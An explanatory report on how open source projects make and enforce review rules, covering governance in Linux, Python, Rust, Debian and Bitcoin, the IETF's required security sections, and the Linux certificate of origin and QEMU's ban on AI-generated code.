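# How open source projects adopt or reject review rules for AI contributions and machine-learning features

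## Who makes the rules in an open source project

Open source software comes with a licence that lets anyone read, copy, change and pass on its code. Much of the world's computing depends on it. Well-known examples include the Linux kernel (the core of an operating system for phones and servers), the programming languages Python and Rust, the compiler toolkit LLVM, the Debian operating system and the payment network Bitcoin. Companies pay many of the people who write this software, but a project usually employs few of its contributors and cannot give them orders. It governs them through review. A contributor submits a change, other people read it, and someone with the authority to decide accepts or rejects it. The project's review norm is what a change must show to be accepted, and it may be written down or exist only in reviewers' habits.

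Artificial intelligence has put pressure on these norms. Contributors now write code, documentation and bug reports with language models, so projects have had to decide whether to accept such work and on what terms. Some projects also ship trained models inside their software, and it is unclear how much of a model a reviewer can check. A project's rules depended a good deal on who had the authority to say no.

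### The path of a patch

A patch is a proposed change to a project's code. On hosting sites such as GitHub, a contributor submits a patch as a pull request. Automatic tests run, reviewers comment, and a maintainer (someone with the right to accept changes into all or part of the project) merges or closes the request.

Changes to the Linux kernel take a longer path. According to *How the development process works*, in the kernel's documentation, a developer works out a design and posts the patch to a mailing list, where other developers review it. If it passes review, the maintainer of the relevant subsystem, such as networking or memory management, adds it to a separate copy of the source code. The patch then goes into linux-next, a tree that combines the pending work of all subsystems so that conflicts show up early. Every two or three months, a "merge window" opens for about two weeks,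 and Linus Torvalds, who started the kernel, pulls the patches the maintainers have collected into the mainline, the official version. Six to ten weeks of bug fixing follow before the release. A minor fix can get through quickly, while a large and controversial change can take years.

A typical Linux kernel release contains about 13,000 changes, far more than one person can read. Of the more than 9,500 patches in version 2.6.38, Torvalds picked 112 himself. For the rest he relied on what kernel developers call the chain of trust. He trusts the subsystem maintainers not to send him bad patches, and they trust the maintainers below them. The chain rarely has more than two or three links. Whether a review rule for Linux takes effect therefore depends mostly on whether these maintainers apply it in their daily work.

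A maintainer's main power is to refuse contributions, and the refusal need not be explicit. According to the Linux kernel documentation, most kernel maintainers have day jobs, and a contributor whose patch gets no complaints but isn't merged should keep updating and resending it. A maintainer can therefore hold up a patch by staying silent, without giving a reason. Even if one maintainer approves a patch, someone further up the chain can still reject it.

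Maintainers cannot assign work. In Python, for example, *PEP Purpose and Guidelines* (Warsaw, Hylton and colleagues, 2000) lets a core developer volunteer to make the final decision on a proposal. If nobody volunteers, Python's leadership looks for someone with the right expertise, and if the search fails, the proposal gets the status "Deferred". Review rules have the same limit, because a project can require a second reader for every AI-assisted patch but cannot make anyone take on that job.

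Maintainers also cannot stop a fork, an independent copy of the project that the licence lets anyone start and run under other rules. Forking takes a lot of work, though, because the people who leave must find their own reviewers, fix their own security holes and persuade users to follow them. Contributors can threaten to fork if they find either a ban on AI or AI-written code intolerable.

### Who has the last word

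Most large open source projects have a central authority, although people often describe them as having none. That authority differs between projects in ways that matter when a project tries to adopt a rule.

Torvalds has the final say in Linux. The kernel's process guide describes him as the only person who can merge patches into the mainline, although others did so for the 4.19 release in 2018, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Linux kernel project continuity*. Williams (2026) posted that text in January 2026 in the patch *Documentation: Project continuity* and called it "a plan for a plan". Under the plan, if the people who run the mainline repository became unable or unwilling to continue, the organiser of the latest Maintainer Summit, an invitation-only meeting, would have 72 hours to open a discussion among its invitees. The invitees would then meet with the Technical Advisory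 Board of the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that supports the kernel, and one of them would announce the next steps within two weeks. The plan does not provide for a general vote of contributors.

An elected five-person Steering Council governs Python. It took over after the language's founder, Guido van Rossum, stepped down in 2018, and it accepts or rejects proposals by majority vote. The core team, the trusted volunteers who manage Python, elects a new council after each feature release. Under *Python Language Governance* (2018), the project's governing document, no more than two council members may work for the same employer, and the core team can dismiss a member or the whole council by a two-thirds vote. Only the core team can change the document, also by two-thirds of the votes cast.

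Rust divides final authority among its teams. The Rust Project's *Introducing the Rust Leadership Council* (2023) announced a new top-level body with one representative from each of nine top-level teams, but left the compiler, the language and the standard library to their teams. Under the Rust Project's *Leadership Council* policies, teams decide autonomously within their own areas. This works well for a question about the compiler, but a rule on AI-assisted contributions affects every team at once, so it is less obvious who should decide it.

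Debian's developers collectively hold the final power and use it by voting on general resolutions. Under Debian's constitution, they can recall the elected Project Leader, override a decision by the Leader or the Leader's delegates, and, with a three-to-one majority, amend the constitution.

*Updated BIP Process* (Murch, 2025), the current guide to Bitcoin Improvement Proposals (BIPs), states, "No formal or informal decision body governs Bitcoin development." Six editors number and publish the proposals. They check that a text is on topic, complete and technically sound, but do not judge whether anyone is likely to adopt it. An editor who declines to publish a proposal keeps it out of the BIP archive but does not prevent its adoption, which depends on the people who write and run Bitcoin software. Blocking a change in Python requires persuading a majority of a five-person council, while blocking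 one in Bitcoin requires persuading an unknown number of people not to run it.

### What proposal documents are for

Small fixes go straight into review. For a large change, or a change to the project's own procedures, many projects ask for a document first. Python's version is the Python Enhancement Proposal, or PEP. Warsaw and colleagues wrote that PEPs are meant to propose major features, collect the community's views on them, and record the reasons for the design. The author has to build consensus and record dissenting opinions. Rejected proposals stay on file so the next person with the same idea can find out what happened to it.

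An editor approves a Python Enhancement Proposal (PEP) for publication if it is complete and properly written. The Steering Council, or someone it has approved for the task, later decides whether to accept it. A rule about contributions would belong in a "Process" PEP, which covers procedures and guidelines. People are typically not free to ignore a Process PEP, though they may ignore an "Informational" one.

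The documents of different projects resemble one another because their founders borrowed from existing models. The oldest model is the Request for Comments (RFC) of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. Barry Warsaw announced Python Enhancement Proposals (PEPs) to Python's developers in July 2000. Someone at a meeting that day had suggested "an IETF-like approach", Warsaw (2000) wrote in *Python Enhancement Proposals (PEPs)*, and he liked it as a model but wasn't sure how much of the formality Python needed. He wanted a newcomer to be able to understand an issue from one text, without having to search the mailing list. The connection to the IETF came partly by chance, through Warsaw's employer. In a 2017 talk, excerpted in the blog post *peps and co*, he recalled that he and his colleagues had worked for CNRI, a research organisation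 that also ran the IETF's conferences.

Bitcoin then copied its process from Python. In September 2011 the developer Amir Taaki told Bitcoin's mailing list that he had adapted the first PEP, in a message titled *Bitcoin Enhancement Proposals (BEPS)*. Taaki's *BIP Purpose and Guidelines* (2011), the version published under the name that Bitcoin kept, includes a note that in many places "text was simply copied and modified". Python's guide refers authors to PEP 7 and PEP 8, its style guides for code, and Bitcoin's refers them to "BIP 8 & 7", apparently because "PEP" was replaced with "BIP".

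A more serious leftover from Python's text was the idea that somebody accepts proposals. Taaki kept the criteria that a proposal must meet "to be accepted", although nobody in Bitcoin had that role. Fourteen years later, Murch was still explaining that acceptance in Bitcoin refers to a vague notion of community interest and support.

Rust's process has a looser connection to Python's PEPs. Its founding document, *The RFC process*, mentions PEPs as the place to look for inspiration if Rust ever wanted something stricter. The name "RFC" can mislead, because an IETF RFC is a published document, often a finished standard, while an RFC in Rust or LLVM is a proposal still under discussion.

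### Rough consensus

The IETF also gave other projects a way to decide without voting. It has participants but no members, so nobody could say who would be entitled to vote. Instead, it works by rough consensus. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that a group has rough consensus when it has properly considered every substantive objection, even if it has not given way to all of them. The working group chair judges whether that has happened, and participants can appeal.

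Resnick's main example is a group of more than a hundred people who broadly agree on a new protocol. A few of them object that it will congest the network and has no mechanism to back off when that happens. Nobody replies. The chair makes a last call for comments, and a hundred people answer that the document is ready. The group still lacks even rough consensus, because nobody has addressed the congestion problem and the number of supporters doesn't resolve it. If the group had discussed the problem and concluded, for stated reasons, that the drawbacks of a fix outweighed its benefits, the chair could have gone ahead despite the objections.

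In a second example, which shows the reverse, a participant loses an argument about which algorithm to use and gets a hundred people, mostly colleagues from the same company, to post messages of support. The chair asks each of them for new information, and none of them replies. The earlier decision can stand even though only five people support it and a hundred oppose it.

All this puts great weight on the chair, who has to tell an answered objection from one that people are tired of hearing. Resnick counted giving up as no consensus at all: if a minority stops arguing out of exhaustion, its technical point remains unaddressed. He was also describing an ideal from which the IETF had drifted. He wrote because working groups increasingly let majorities win, and an older IETF guideline had encouraged head-counting with the remark that 51% of a group falls short of rough consensus and 99% is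 better than rough. Projects that borrow the idea without borrowing the chair have a further difficulty, since it is then unclear who declares an objection answered. (Bitcoin has written its own definition, with a minimum discussion period of a month.)

Opponents of a proposed rule need enough votes to block it if the project decides by vote, but under rough consensus one person may be able to stop it by raising a good objection that nobody answers.

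### Two subjects of review

Open source rules about AI cover AI-assisted contributions and ML components. An AI-assisted contribution is code, text or a bug report that a person made partly or wholly with a language model and submitted. An ML component is a trained model, or code that runs or trains one, that ships as part of the software.

The most common complaint about AI-assisted contributions is that they overload reviewers. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, read the AI rules of 67 prominent projects and the discussions around them, and found that maintainers repeatedly said models make patches easier to write but no easier to review. At Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, a member of the technical steering committee submitted 19,000 lines generated with the coding agent Claude Code, and more than 80 developers signed a petition to ban AI-assisted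 contributions. The study covers only projects that already had AI rules, so it is good evidence of what worries maintainers but not of how many are worried.

Defects are the next risk, and they have become harder to spot. Tidy code used to be some sign of a careful author, but the maintainers of Metasploit, a security testing tool, described AI-assisted submissions that were "well-formatted, looked really neat, and did nothing it said it did". A model may also reproduce code from its training data without its licence. The developers of the NetBSD operating system presume all model output to be "tainted" unless the project's core team approves it in writing beforehand.

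Yang and colleagues found malice mainly in security reporting, where the maintainers of the data-transfer tool curl complained that people were reporting invented vulnerabilities to collect rewards. A contributor who hides a back door in a useful-looking patch can do far more damage. Attackers had this idea long before language models existed, but a model should make the useful-looking part of the patch easier to produce.

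An ML component poses other problems, whoever wrote the patch that adds it. Reviewers can't read a trained model line by line as they would ordinary code, because it is a large table of numbers, and tests show its behaviour only on the inputs tried. A model is also harder to verify by rebuilding it. Independent people can check that an ordinary program really comes from its published source by compiling that source and comparing the results bit for bit. Training a model usually involves randomness and depends on the hardware, so two runs on the same data seldom give an identical model, and a large run costs more than volunteers can pay. The training data is often unavailable because it is secret, too big to distribute, or under a licence that forbids sharing it. Without it, nobody can properly retrain the model or search the data for examples that an attacker planted.

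A rule about AI contributions does little to govern machine-learning features, and vice versa. If a project only requires contributors to disclose AI help, a person could still write a patch by hand that adds an unexplained model to the software. A requirement to publish training data would not apply to a patch of ordinary code written by a language model.

### Four questions about any rule

How much a review rule amounts to in such a project depends on the answers to four questions.

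A leader, a council, a majority of voters or a single person with an unanswered objection may be able to block a proposed rule. The maintainers who would have to apply the rule may also block it by quietly declining to do so.

The wording of a project's rule matters, and so does where it appears. A "must" in the contribution guide is stronger than a "should", and newcomers are unlikely ever to see a leader's remark on a mailing list.

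For AI-assisted contributions, the hardest thing to find out is often whether people followed the rule, because contributors who use a model without disclosing it leave no trace. A count of disclosures therefore gives a minimum for AI use but not a rate of compliance.

Maintainers can enforce a review rule by closing a pull request, reverting a merged change, or barring a contributor. If there are no such cases, contributors may be obeying the rule, or they may be breaking it in ways reviewers can't detect.

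## The security section required in internet standards

Since 1993, the IETF has required every RFC to have a section headed "Security Considerations". This is a rare case of volunteers having to write about safety in every proposal for decades, and researchers have measured what they wrote.

### One sentence in 1993

*SoK* (2016), a survey of design mistakes in internet protocols, traces the rule to 1992, when it covered only finished standards. Jon Postel, who edited the RFC series, extended it to all RFCs in *Instructions to RFC Authors* (RFC 1543, 1993). His one-sentence rule required each RFC to have a section near the end discussing the security considerations of its main topic. He didn't define a security consideration or say how much discussion was enough. His own security section reads, "This RFC raises no security issues (however, see Section 6)." Section 6 is about how to write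 an introduction, so the cross-reference is apparently a slip. The appendix reprints part of a joke standard for sending data by carrier pigeon, which discusses security more fully than Postel's own section and recommends encryption when the birds fly in "a tactical environment".

Whitaker, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Thou Shalt Discuss Security*, found the first Security Considerations section in a 1990 RFC that Postel co-wrote. It read, "Security issues are not discussed in this memo," a stock sentence for RFC authors who did not address security.

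That sentence was still in use after the 1993 rule. In March 1997 the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the IETF's technical direction, held a security workshop with 24 participants. Bellovin (1998) wrote in *Report of the IAB Security Architecture Workshop* that getting rid of the phrase would require giving authors guidance on what an acceptable analysis looked like. It was less clear who would do the analysis. Protocol designers often lacked the time, interest or training. Security specialists might not care about the protocol, and Bellovin noted that "we cannot order them to serve."

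Atkinson (1997) drafted *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* that July, but the draft expired. Rescorla and Korver (2003) later published RFC 3552, which has the same title and is based heavily on a note by Atkinson. The IETF still uses it.

### What the 2003 guidelines ask for

Rescorla and Korver begin with a threat model, a description of what an attacker can do. They normally assume that the computers at both ends of a connection have not been hacked, because protecting against a hacked computer is extraordinarily difficult. They also assume that the attacker has nearly complete control of the network between the two computers and can read, remove or undetectably change any packet, or forge a new one. Standards writers may not assume that a firewall will protect the protocol, since people often deploy protocols meant for closed networks on the open internet, and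 some attackers are insiders.

The authors of an RFC then have to sort the possible attacks. They must say which attacks are out of scope and why, which ones the protocol is vulnerable to, and which ones it protects against. They must consider at least these:

- eavesdropping
- replay, in which an attacker records a message and sends it again (a card payment can go through twice even if the attacker can't read it)
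- inserting, deleting or modifying messages
- a man-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker poses as each party to the other.

Authors must also identify possible denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until legitimate users can't reach it. If the protocol depends on a separate security layer, they must specify what protection they expect from that layer, not just name it.

The last step is to describe the residual risk, which is the danger left to users and operators once the defences are in place. It may come from faulty implementations, a weak cipher, a break-in to a related system, or attacks that the protocol doesn't address. Operators may need this description most, but it is only an ordinary "should", while considering the listed attacks is a capitalised "MUST", which the IETF reserves for firm requirements.

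The section mostly requires disclosure. A protocol can be open to an attack as long as its authors explain that it is. Rescorla and Korver also set a few limits on the design. IETF standards may not rely on unprotected passwords, and the steering group will generally not approve a standards-track protocol without strong authentication.

### Email before and after

To show what they wanted, Rescorla and Korver rewrote the security section for SMTP, the protocol that carries email between servers. The original SMTP standard had no such section. A 2001 revision added one of 1,256 words. It warned that even fairly casual users could forge a sender's address, and it recommended digital signatures. It also covered smaller leaks, such as servers revealing the names of people on blind copy. Whitaker and colleagues later searched the 2001 section for keywords on ten security topics and found only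 one, authentication.

The rewritten section has 2,638 words and covers six of the ten. It states that an eavesdropper can read any message sent over plain SMTP and that users have to trust every gateway along the route. It then describes the available defences and their limits. Encrypting the connection between two servers protects a message only on that stretch, and the sender can still put a false name in the "From" line. Encrypting the message itself protects it all the way to the recipient, but an observer can still see who is writing to whom, and an attacker can replay the message. None of the defences does much against denial of service. Implementers could learn from the 2001 text that email was insecure, but the new one also helped them choose a remedy. Two security specialists wrote it for somebody else's protocol, though, so it is a model rather than a sample of what working groups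 produce.

In their second example, Rescorla and Korver questioned the design of VRRP, a protocol that lets a backup router take over when the main one fails. Its 1998 standard offered several kinds of authentication. They pointed out that an attacker on the same local network could do similar damage without defeating the authentication. Two routers with mismatched passwords would also each try to act as the main router, which would destabilise the network. They concluded that authentication was a bad idea for VRRP, and the 2004 revision dropped it.

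### Who can hold a document back

The RFC Editor could enforce the rule from the start, since Postel's instructions allowed it to return a memo to its author for more work. Standards-track documents also needed approval from the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), whose members, the area directors, each oversee a field such as routing or security. The IETF's *Checklist for Internet-Drafts (IDs) submitted for RFC publication* (2008) applied the requirement earlier, to every Internet-Draft, the working version of a future RFC.

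According to the IETF's wiki, a volunteer group called the security directorate typically reviews each draft during the final call for comments and before the IESG considers it. The directorate reviews even administrative documents. The IETF's *Secdir review of draft-housley-sow-author-statistics-00* (2015), for example, concerns a plan to collect statistics about authors. It opens with the directorate's standard request that editors treat the review like any other comment, so the review is only advice.

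Kivinen (2025), in *Secdir Statistics IETF 123*, counted 225 completed reviews in the year to July 2025. Reviewers found 116 documents ready, small flaws in 66, and more serious problems in the other 43. They finished 70 of the reviews late, and another 51 assignments produced no review, which supports Bellovin's worry about volunteers.

Any area director on the IESG can enter a "Discuss" on a document, and a standards-track document cannot normally pass while one is open (IESG, 2025). The director has to explain the objection in writing. If the document comes back for a second meeting with only one Discuss and no other director supports it, the document passes as long as it has enough votes otherwise. *DISCUSS Criteria in IESG Review* (Peterson, 2005) lists serious security holes and a missing Security Considerations section among the grounds for a Discuss. This gives a security objection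 more force than it has under rough consensus alone, because a named official can hold the document until somebody answers the objection.

### Thirty years of security sections

Whitaker and colleagues analysed 8,437 RFCs published between 1969 and 2018. They compared RFCs published before the 1993 rule, between the rule and the 2003 guidelines, and after the guidelines.

| Average per RFC | Before October 1993 | October 1993 to July 2003 | After July 2003 |
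|---|---|---|---|
| Has a security section | 27% | 94% | 99% |
| Words in that section | 39 | 170 | 324 |
| Topics covered there, out of ten | 0.09 | 0.68 | 1.3 |
| Words on security anywhere in the RFC | 319 | 952 | 1,277 |

These figures are some evidence against the common view that the bare heading produced only boilerplate. The emptiest sections date from before the rule, when including one was voluntary. The share of RFCs with a security section also rose from zero to over 90% within a single year before the 1993 rule. Whitaker and colleagues suggest that either the rule confirmed an existing consensus or RFC authors expected it. The sections' length and coverage rose only after the rule. Authors also wrote more about security in the rest of the document, so they weren't just moving old text under a new heading.

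However, a few long sections can raise the average even if many others are only one line, and Rescorla and Korver still described the sections as historically "relatively weak" in 2003. There was also no comparison group, and authors might have written more about security without any rule because attacks on the internet were increasing throughout the 1990s.

The study measured the quantity of security text better than its quality. To count security text throughout an RFC, it used a classifier that missed 44% of the paragraphs experts had labelled as security-related. It counted topics by keyword, and even after 2003 the average section mentioned little more than one topic in ten. Some of the added words may be approved boilerplate, since the IETF supplied ready-made security paragraphs, with notes on when to use them, for documents that define the settings of network devices.

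### Privacy without a required heading

The IETF took a less strict approach to privacy than to security. RFC 6973, *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols*, which Alissa Cooper and colleagues wrote in 2013, describes threats such as surveillance and the linking of separate records about one person. It lists questions for authors to consider, such as whether a protocol could expose less identifying data. But the RFC is informational, and it lets authors decide whether their document needs a privacy section.

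RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, followed in 2014, a year after Edward Snowden disclosed mass surveillance by intelligence agencies. Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig wrote it, and the IETF adopted it as a Best Current Practice, the same status as RFC 3552. RFC 7258 commits the IETF to making such monitoring harder where possible. Authors must be able to explain how they considered the threat and, where relevant, justify their design, but the RFC expressly doesn't require a new section on monitoring.

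The difference matters most when an author has done nothing. Anyone can see that a required security section is missing, but a reviewer has to think to ask for a privacy analysis. RFC 7258 gave reviewers an agreed reason to ask, and it affected what the IETF worked on. Later in 2014, the IETF set up a working group to encrypt the lookups that turn website names into network addresses. The group cited RFC 7258 in its charter and published its first encryption standard in 2016, though Snowden's disclosures might have prompted that work anyway. It is harder to tell how much the guidance in RFC 6973 changed ordinary documents. Whitaker and colleagues counted privacy discussion as security text, so their study can't answer that question.

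### Guidance or the power to block

The average security section more than quadrupled in length in the decade before RFC 3552 and roughly doubled after it. The detailed guidance in RFC 3552 therefore cannot explain most of the proportional growth, although Bellovin's workshop report did include a short list of recommendations in 1998. Throughout the decade before RFC 3552, the RFC Editor could return a document and the IESG could refuse one. Whitaker and colleagues themselves call the 1993 rule, which always required more than a heading, "effectively enforced".

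In about half of the documents, the amount of security text stayed low from the first draft on, while in the rest it grew as the draft neared completion, which is when reviewers and the IESG get involved. This growth is consistent with authors responding to reviewers or preparing for them. Authors may also have waited to write about security until the design had settled, or padded the section to the expected length.

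The doubling after 2003 is harder to attribute to a single cause. Peterson was writing down the grounds for blocking a document within two years of the new guidelines, so authors got better instructions and reviewers got clearer grounds for refusal at nearly the same time. The two changes probably depended on each other, because a director can hardly hold up a document for a poor analysis if nobody has said what a good one contains, and authors can ignore guidance that no reviewer applies.

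Unlike written guidance, reviewers can ask about a new kind of attack the week it appears. The guidelines have aged, and Whitaker and colleagues noted that they omit modern side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from the way hardware behaves. Nir and Westerlund (2016) began a revision, but it expired the following year. The IETF's official guidance, *BCP 72*, still consists of the 2003 text and one narrow addition about the temporary numeric identifiers that protocols use.

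Review can also miss security flaws, as the IESG's did with RFC 8342, a 2018 standard for managing network devices. Its 115-word security section, about the median length for an RFC, states that the design has no security impact. Researchers later showed that the standard made a denial-of-service attack possible because it did not specify which part of the system should clear out expired rules.

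## The Linux certificate of origin and QEMU's ban on AI code

The IETF asks every author for a written analysis, but the Linux kernel documents the origin of its code with one line per patch, "Signed-off-by:" followed by the contributor's name and email address. By adding this line, the contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that they have the right to submit the code. Linus Torvalds proposed the DCO in 2004, and many other projects adopted it. Twenty years later, developers who had been signing it disagreed about whether anyone could honestly do so for code written by a language model.

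### A reply to SCO

In 2003 the software company SCO sued IBM, alleging that IBM had put SCO's Unix code into Linux. SCO also claimed to own kernel code that Torvalds had written more than a decade earlier. Kernel developers could refute such claims, but Torvalds (2004) complained in *Explicitly documenting patch submission* that they had to search mailing list archives from 1992 to do it.

Torvalds wanted better records in case the same thing happened ten years later. The kernel's change logs already documented where a patch came from fairly well. He proposed recording everyone who had passed it on too, since a maintainer usually trusts the person who sent a patch but may never have heard of its author. Each person in the chain would sign off, and so certify one of three things:

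- (a) They created the contribution, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the licence indicated in the file.
- (b) The contribution builds on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable open source licence, and that licence allows them to submit it with changes.
- (c) Someone who had certified (a), (b) or (c) gave them the contribution directly, and they have not modified it.

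A later version, DCO 1.1, adds clause (d), in which the signer agrees that the contribution and sign-off will stay on the public record.

Other kernel developers questioned the plan over the next two days. One asked whether people would have to print and sign the certificate, and Torvalds said no. Another wanted different labels for different actions. Torvalds refused because they would all have the same technical meaning, "I have the right to pass on this patch". A third thought submitting a patch could itself count as agreement, but Torvalds wanted people to put their names to an explicit statement.

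The DCO spread partly because it is simple. Some projects instead use a contributor licence agreement, a contract that a newcomer or their employer may want a lawyer to read, but the DCO requires no contract. A script can check for the sign-off line, and a maintainer can send back any patch that lacks it. QEMU, a widely used program that lets one computer imitate another, makes the line mandatory. Its *Code provenance* policy points contributors to a setting in the version-control tool git that adds the line automatically.

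The line's simplicity also makes it easy to add without reading the certificate. Torvalds even hoped that, after a few rejected patches, people would "just do the sign-off without even thinking about it". A script can check that the line is present, but it can't verify that what the contributor certifies is true.

A valid sign-off also doesn't show that code is safe or that anyone reviewed it. QEMU has separate tags for reviewing and testing. When a QEMU maintainer accepts a patch, their own sign-off records that they checked for earlier sign-offs, and they add "Reviewed-by" if they also reviewed the code. The chain of names is still useful after something goes wrong. Torvalds wrote that when he found a bug, he wanted the name of the responsible maintainer more than that of an author who might no longer be active.

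### QEMU decides that nobody can sign

Berrangé (2024) sent QEMU's developers a draft ban on AI-generated code in May 2024. The project adopted a revised version in June 2025, after three other developers approved it. Under the policy, QEMU declines any contribution that its maintainers know or suspect includes AI-generated content. Contributors may still use AI for research, debugging or analysing code, as long as the patch contains none of the output.

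In the patch *docs: define policy forbidding use of AI code generators*, Berrangé argued for the ban on copyright grounds. Language models are often trained on large amounts of material under restrictive terms. Even a model trained only on open source code would probably have learned from code under many licences, some incompatible with QEMU's. Nobody had settled what this meant for the licence of the output, and Berrangé distrusted the assurances of AI vendors, who have an interest in the answer. He concluded that a contributor of AI-generated code could not credibly claim to comply with clause (b) or (c). He expected the law and the tools to improve, and wrote that it was "best to start strict and safe, then relax."

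Michael Tsirkin, a QEMU maintainer who had been away, objected nine days after this version went out. He wanted to let a model do routine refactoring, such as changing a function and updating all the code that calls it. He argued that only the decision to make the change is creative, so the rest has nothing to do with copyright. Kevin Wolf, who had approved the ban, replied that conventional tools already did this reliably. Stefan Hajnoczi, who had also approved it, partly agreed with Tsirkin, since describing a refactoring in English is easier than programming an older tool to do it. He suggested that contributors avoid AI for anything they thought copyrightable.

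Tsirkin also asked who would do the suspecting and whether the rule was "draconian". Berrangé said he meant cases in which a reviewer sees obvious signs of AI output that the contributor hasn't declared. That standard works best against bad output, because a contributor who submits good AI-written code without declaring it is unlikely to arouse suspicion.

### The kernel leaves it to the signer

The kernel's developers kept the DCO and allowed AI-written code. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* guide forbids AI agents from adding a sign-off, because "only humans can legally certify" the DCO. The person submitting the patch must review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, sign it, and take full responsibility for it. The duty to review goes further than the DCO, which doesn't require a signer to have read the code. The kernel also has an "Assisted-by"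 tag for disclosing AI help.

The Linux Foundation, which supports many projects besides the kernel, is similarly permissive. Its *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development* allows AI-generated code on two conditions. Contributors should check that the AI tool's terms of use don't conflict with the project's licence. If the output includes someone else's copyrighted material, they should also confirm they have permission to use it, and credit the owner. The guidance mentions tools that suppress or flag output resembling existing code. It also lets each project set its own rules.

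The second condition is harder to meet, because a contributor has to recognise copied code before they can ask permission to use it. A similarity filter helps only if it has the original code to compare with.

### The three clauses applied to a model

The two projects have little to disagree about under clause (c), which covers code that another person has already certified. A language model is not a person, so it cannot provide that certification. The kernel's ban on sign-offs by AI agents has the same effect.

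QEMU's best argument rests on clause (b). If a model's output is based on earlier work, the contributor has to believe that the work had a suitable licence, and they usually don't know which work it was. But contributors certify this only to the best of their knowledge. QEMU's policy sets a higher standard by requiring them to "fully understand" the copyright and licence status of what they submit. Few people could meet that standard even for code they wrote by hand, because programmers also half-remember code they have read. A defender of the ban could answer that a person at least knows roughly where they learned something, while someone using a model has almost nothing to base a belief on.

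QEMU's policy doesn't discuss clause (a) separately. A developer who designs a change, has a model write some of it and then corrects the result can plausibly claim to have created it "in part". The claim is much weaker for someone who types one sentence and submits the result unchanged. The kernel's guide doesn't distinguish between these two people as long as both review the code, and it doesn't say which clause they should rely on. Both also need the right to submit the code, and a signer can't establish that by reading it carefully, because reading won't reveal that a passage matches a file the signer has never seen.

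The kernel's rule therefore makes clear who is responsible but does little to prevent copying. If a model did reproduce protected code, the project would still have to remove it, whoever had signed. coreboot, which writes the software a computer runs when it starts up, also uses the DCO. Its *Contributing* page leaves the burden on the submitter, with or without AI, and states that the project removes or replaces code that violates someone's rights. This plan is reasonable for a self-contained file but much harder to carry out for code that hundreds of later changes depend on.

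By 2026 some QEMU developers thought the ban was too cautious. Bonzini (2026), in *docs/devel: relax policy on AI-generated contributions*, pointed out that projects accepting AI-assisted work had not run into serious legal trouble. He also thought the law seemed to be moving towards treating model output as uncopyrightable. If so, nobody would own the output itself, and the main remaining danger would be that a model accidentally copies existing code. The lack of lawsuits is only moderate evidence that this rarely happens, since copying inside a large program can go unnoticed for years. Bonzini, too, considered it impractical to rely on contributors to notice such copying.

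### Gentoo and NetBSD

Two operating system projects had banned AI-written code before QEMU did. On 14 April 2024, the council of Gentoo, a version of Linux, voted unanimously for a ban. The motion, which Górny (2024) announced in *AI policy approved*, forbids contributing any content created "with the assistance of" AI language tools. Read literally, this covers even patches that a person wrote and a model tidied up.

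Copyright was only one of Gentoo's reasons, according to heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code*. Michał Górny also argued that models are good at producing "plausible-looking nonsense" and that he didn't trust every contributor to catch it. He objected on ethical grounds too, saying that AI companies waste energy, cost IT workers their jobs, and make spam and fraud easier. The council can revisit the ban if someone makes the case for a tool that avoids the copyright, quality and ethical problems. A court ruling that made AI output safe to license would meet QEMU's main objection but wouldn't address Gentoo's concerns about quality and ethics.

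NetBSD presumes that AI-written code is "tainted", a word its developers also use for code with an unclear or unsuitable licence, so its reasoning is closer to QEMU's. Under this presumption, reviewers don't have to show that a particular patch copied anything. The online game Veloren has a policy in almost the same words.

### Efforts to relax QEMU's ban

QEMU's original policy allowed exceptions only if the contributor could demonstrate the licence and copyright status of a tool's output to the maintainers' satisfaction. Since the ban rested on the claim that this status was unclear, hardly anyone could have qualified. Bonzini's *docs/code-provenance: make the exception process more prominent* replaced the test with an informal discussion. A contributor would explain what they wanted to use AI for, and the project would decide whether they could credibly claim to comply with the DCO in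 that situation. He wrote that an exception would mean that the project was comfortable with a reasonable argument, but would not "solve the AI copyright problem".

Bonzini also proposed an exception for mechanical changes with "limited creative content", much as Tsirkin had wanted, but the policy didn't include it. The policy was meant to list any exceptions the project agreed on, and in May 2026 the list was still empty.

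That month Tsirkin (2026) tried again with *code-provenance: add exceptions*. One of his proposed exceptions would have covered contributions whose creative part was clearly specific to QEMU and so came from the contributor's prompt. Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, found this too broad and asked for a discussion before anyone changed the text.

A few days later Bonzini posted a longer proposal, which would have allowed AI for four kinds of work:

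- mechanical changes, preferably with a conventional tool if one can do the job
- bug fixes of up to 20 lines, not counting tests
- documentation and code comments
- tests, if the contributor confirms that each one checks what it is meant to check.

A new "AI-used-for" tag would tell reviewers what the contributor had used AI for. Anything else would need a maintainer's agreement in advance.

Bonzini chose these limits so that the project could easily remove the work later if it turned out to contain copied code, and to limit the load on reviewers. The limits don't follow from the DCO, since a 20-line fix can infringe copyright just as a 2,000-line feature can.

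Maydell noticed that the two aims conflicted. A maintainer who volunteers to review a large AI-written patch takes on the extra work, so it made sense to let them decide. But the whole project would have to deal with any copied code in the core of QEMU, so he thought one maintainer should not be able to waive that limit. Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might be able to tell when code was too specific to QEMU to be a copy. Maydell also had doubts about AI-written documentation, which no compiler or test can check. He was happy for people to use AI to translate or correct their own text, but not to draft documentation from scratch.

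QEMU's ban was still in place with its original wording on 12 October 2026, according to Open Source Says No, a website that tracks such policies. In November the site listed 22 projects with bans, including the programming language Zig and the browser engine Servo. Gentoo's motion has no end date, so lifting it would take another council decision. NetBSD's core team can approve AI-written code case by case without changing the rule. Libreboot, a project that replaces the proprietary start-up software on computers, dropped its total ban in November. It now aims to reduce AI-generated contributions and allows exceptions when necessary, according to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026).

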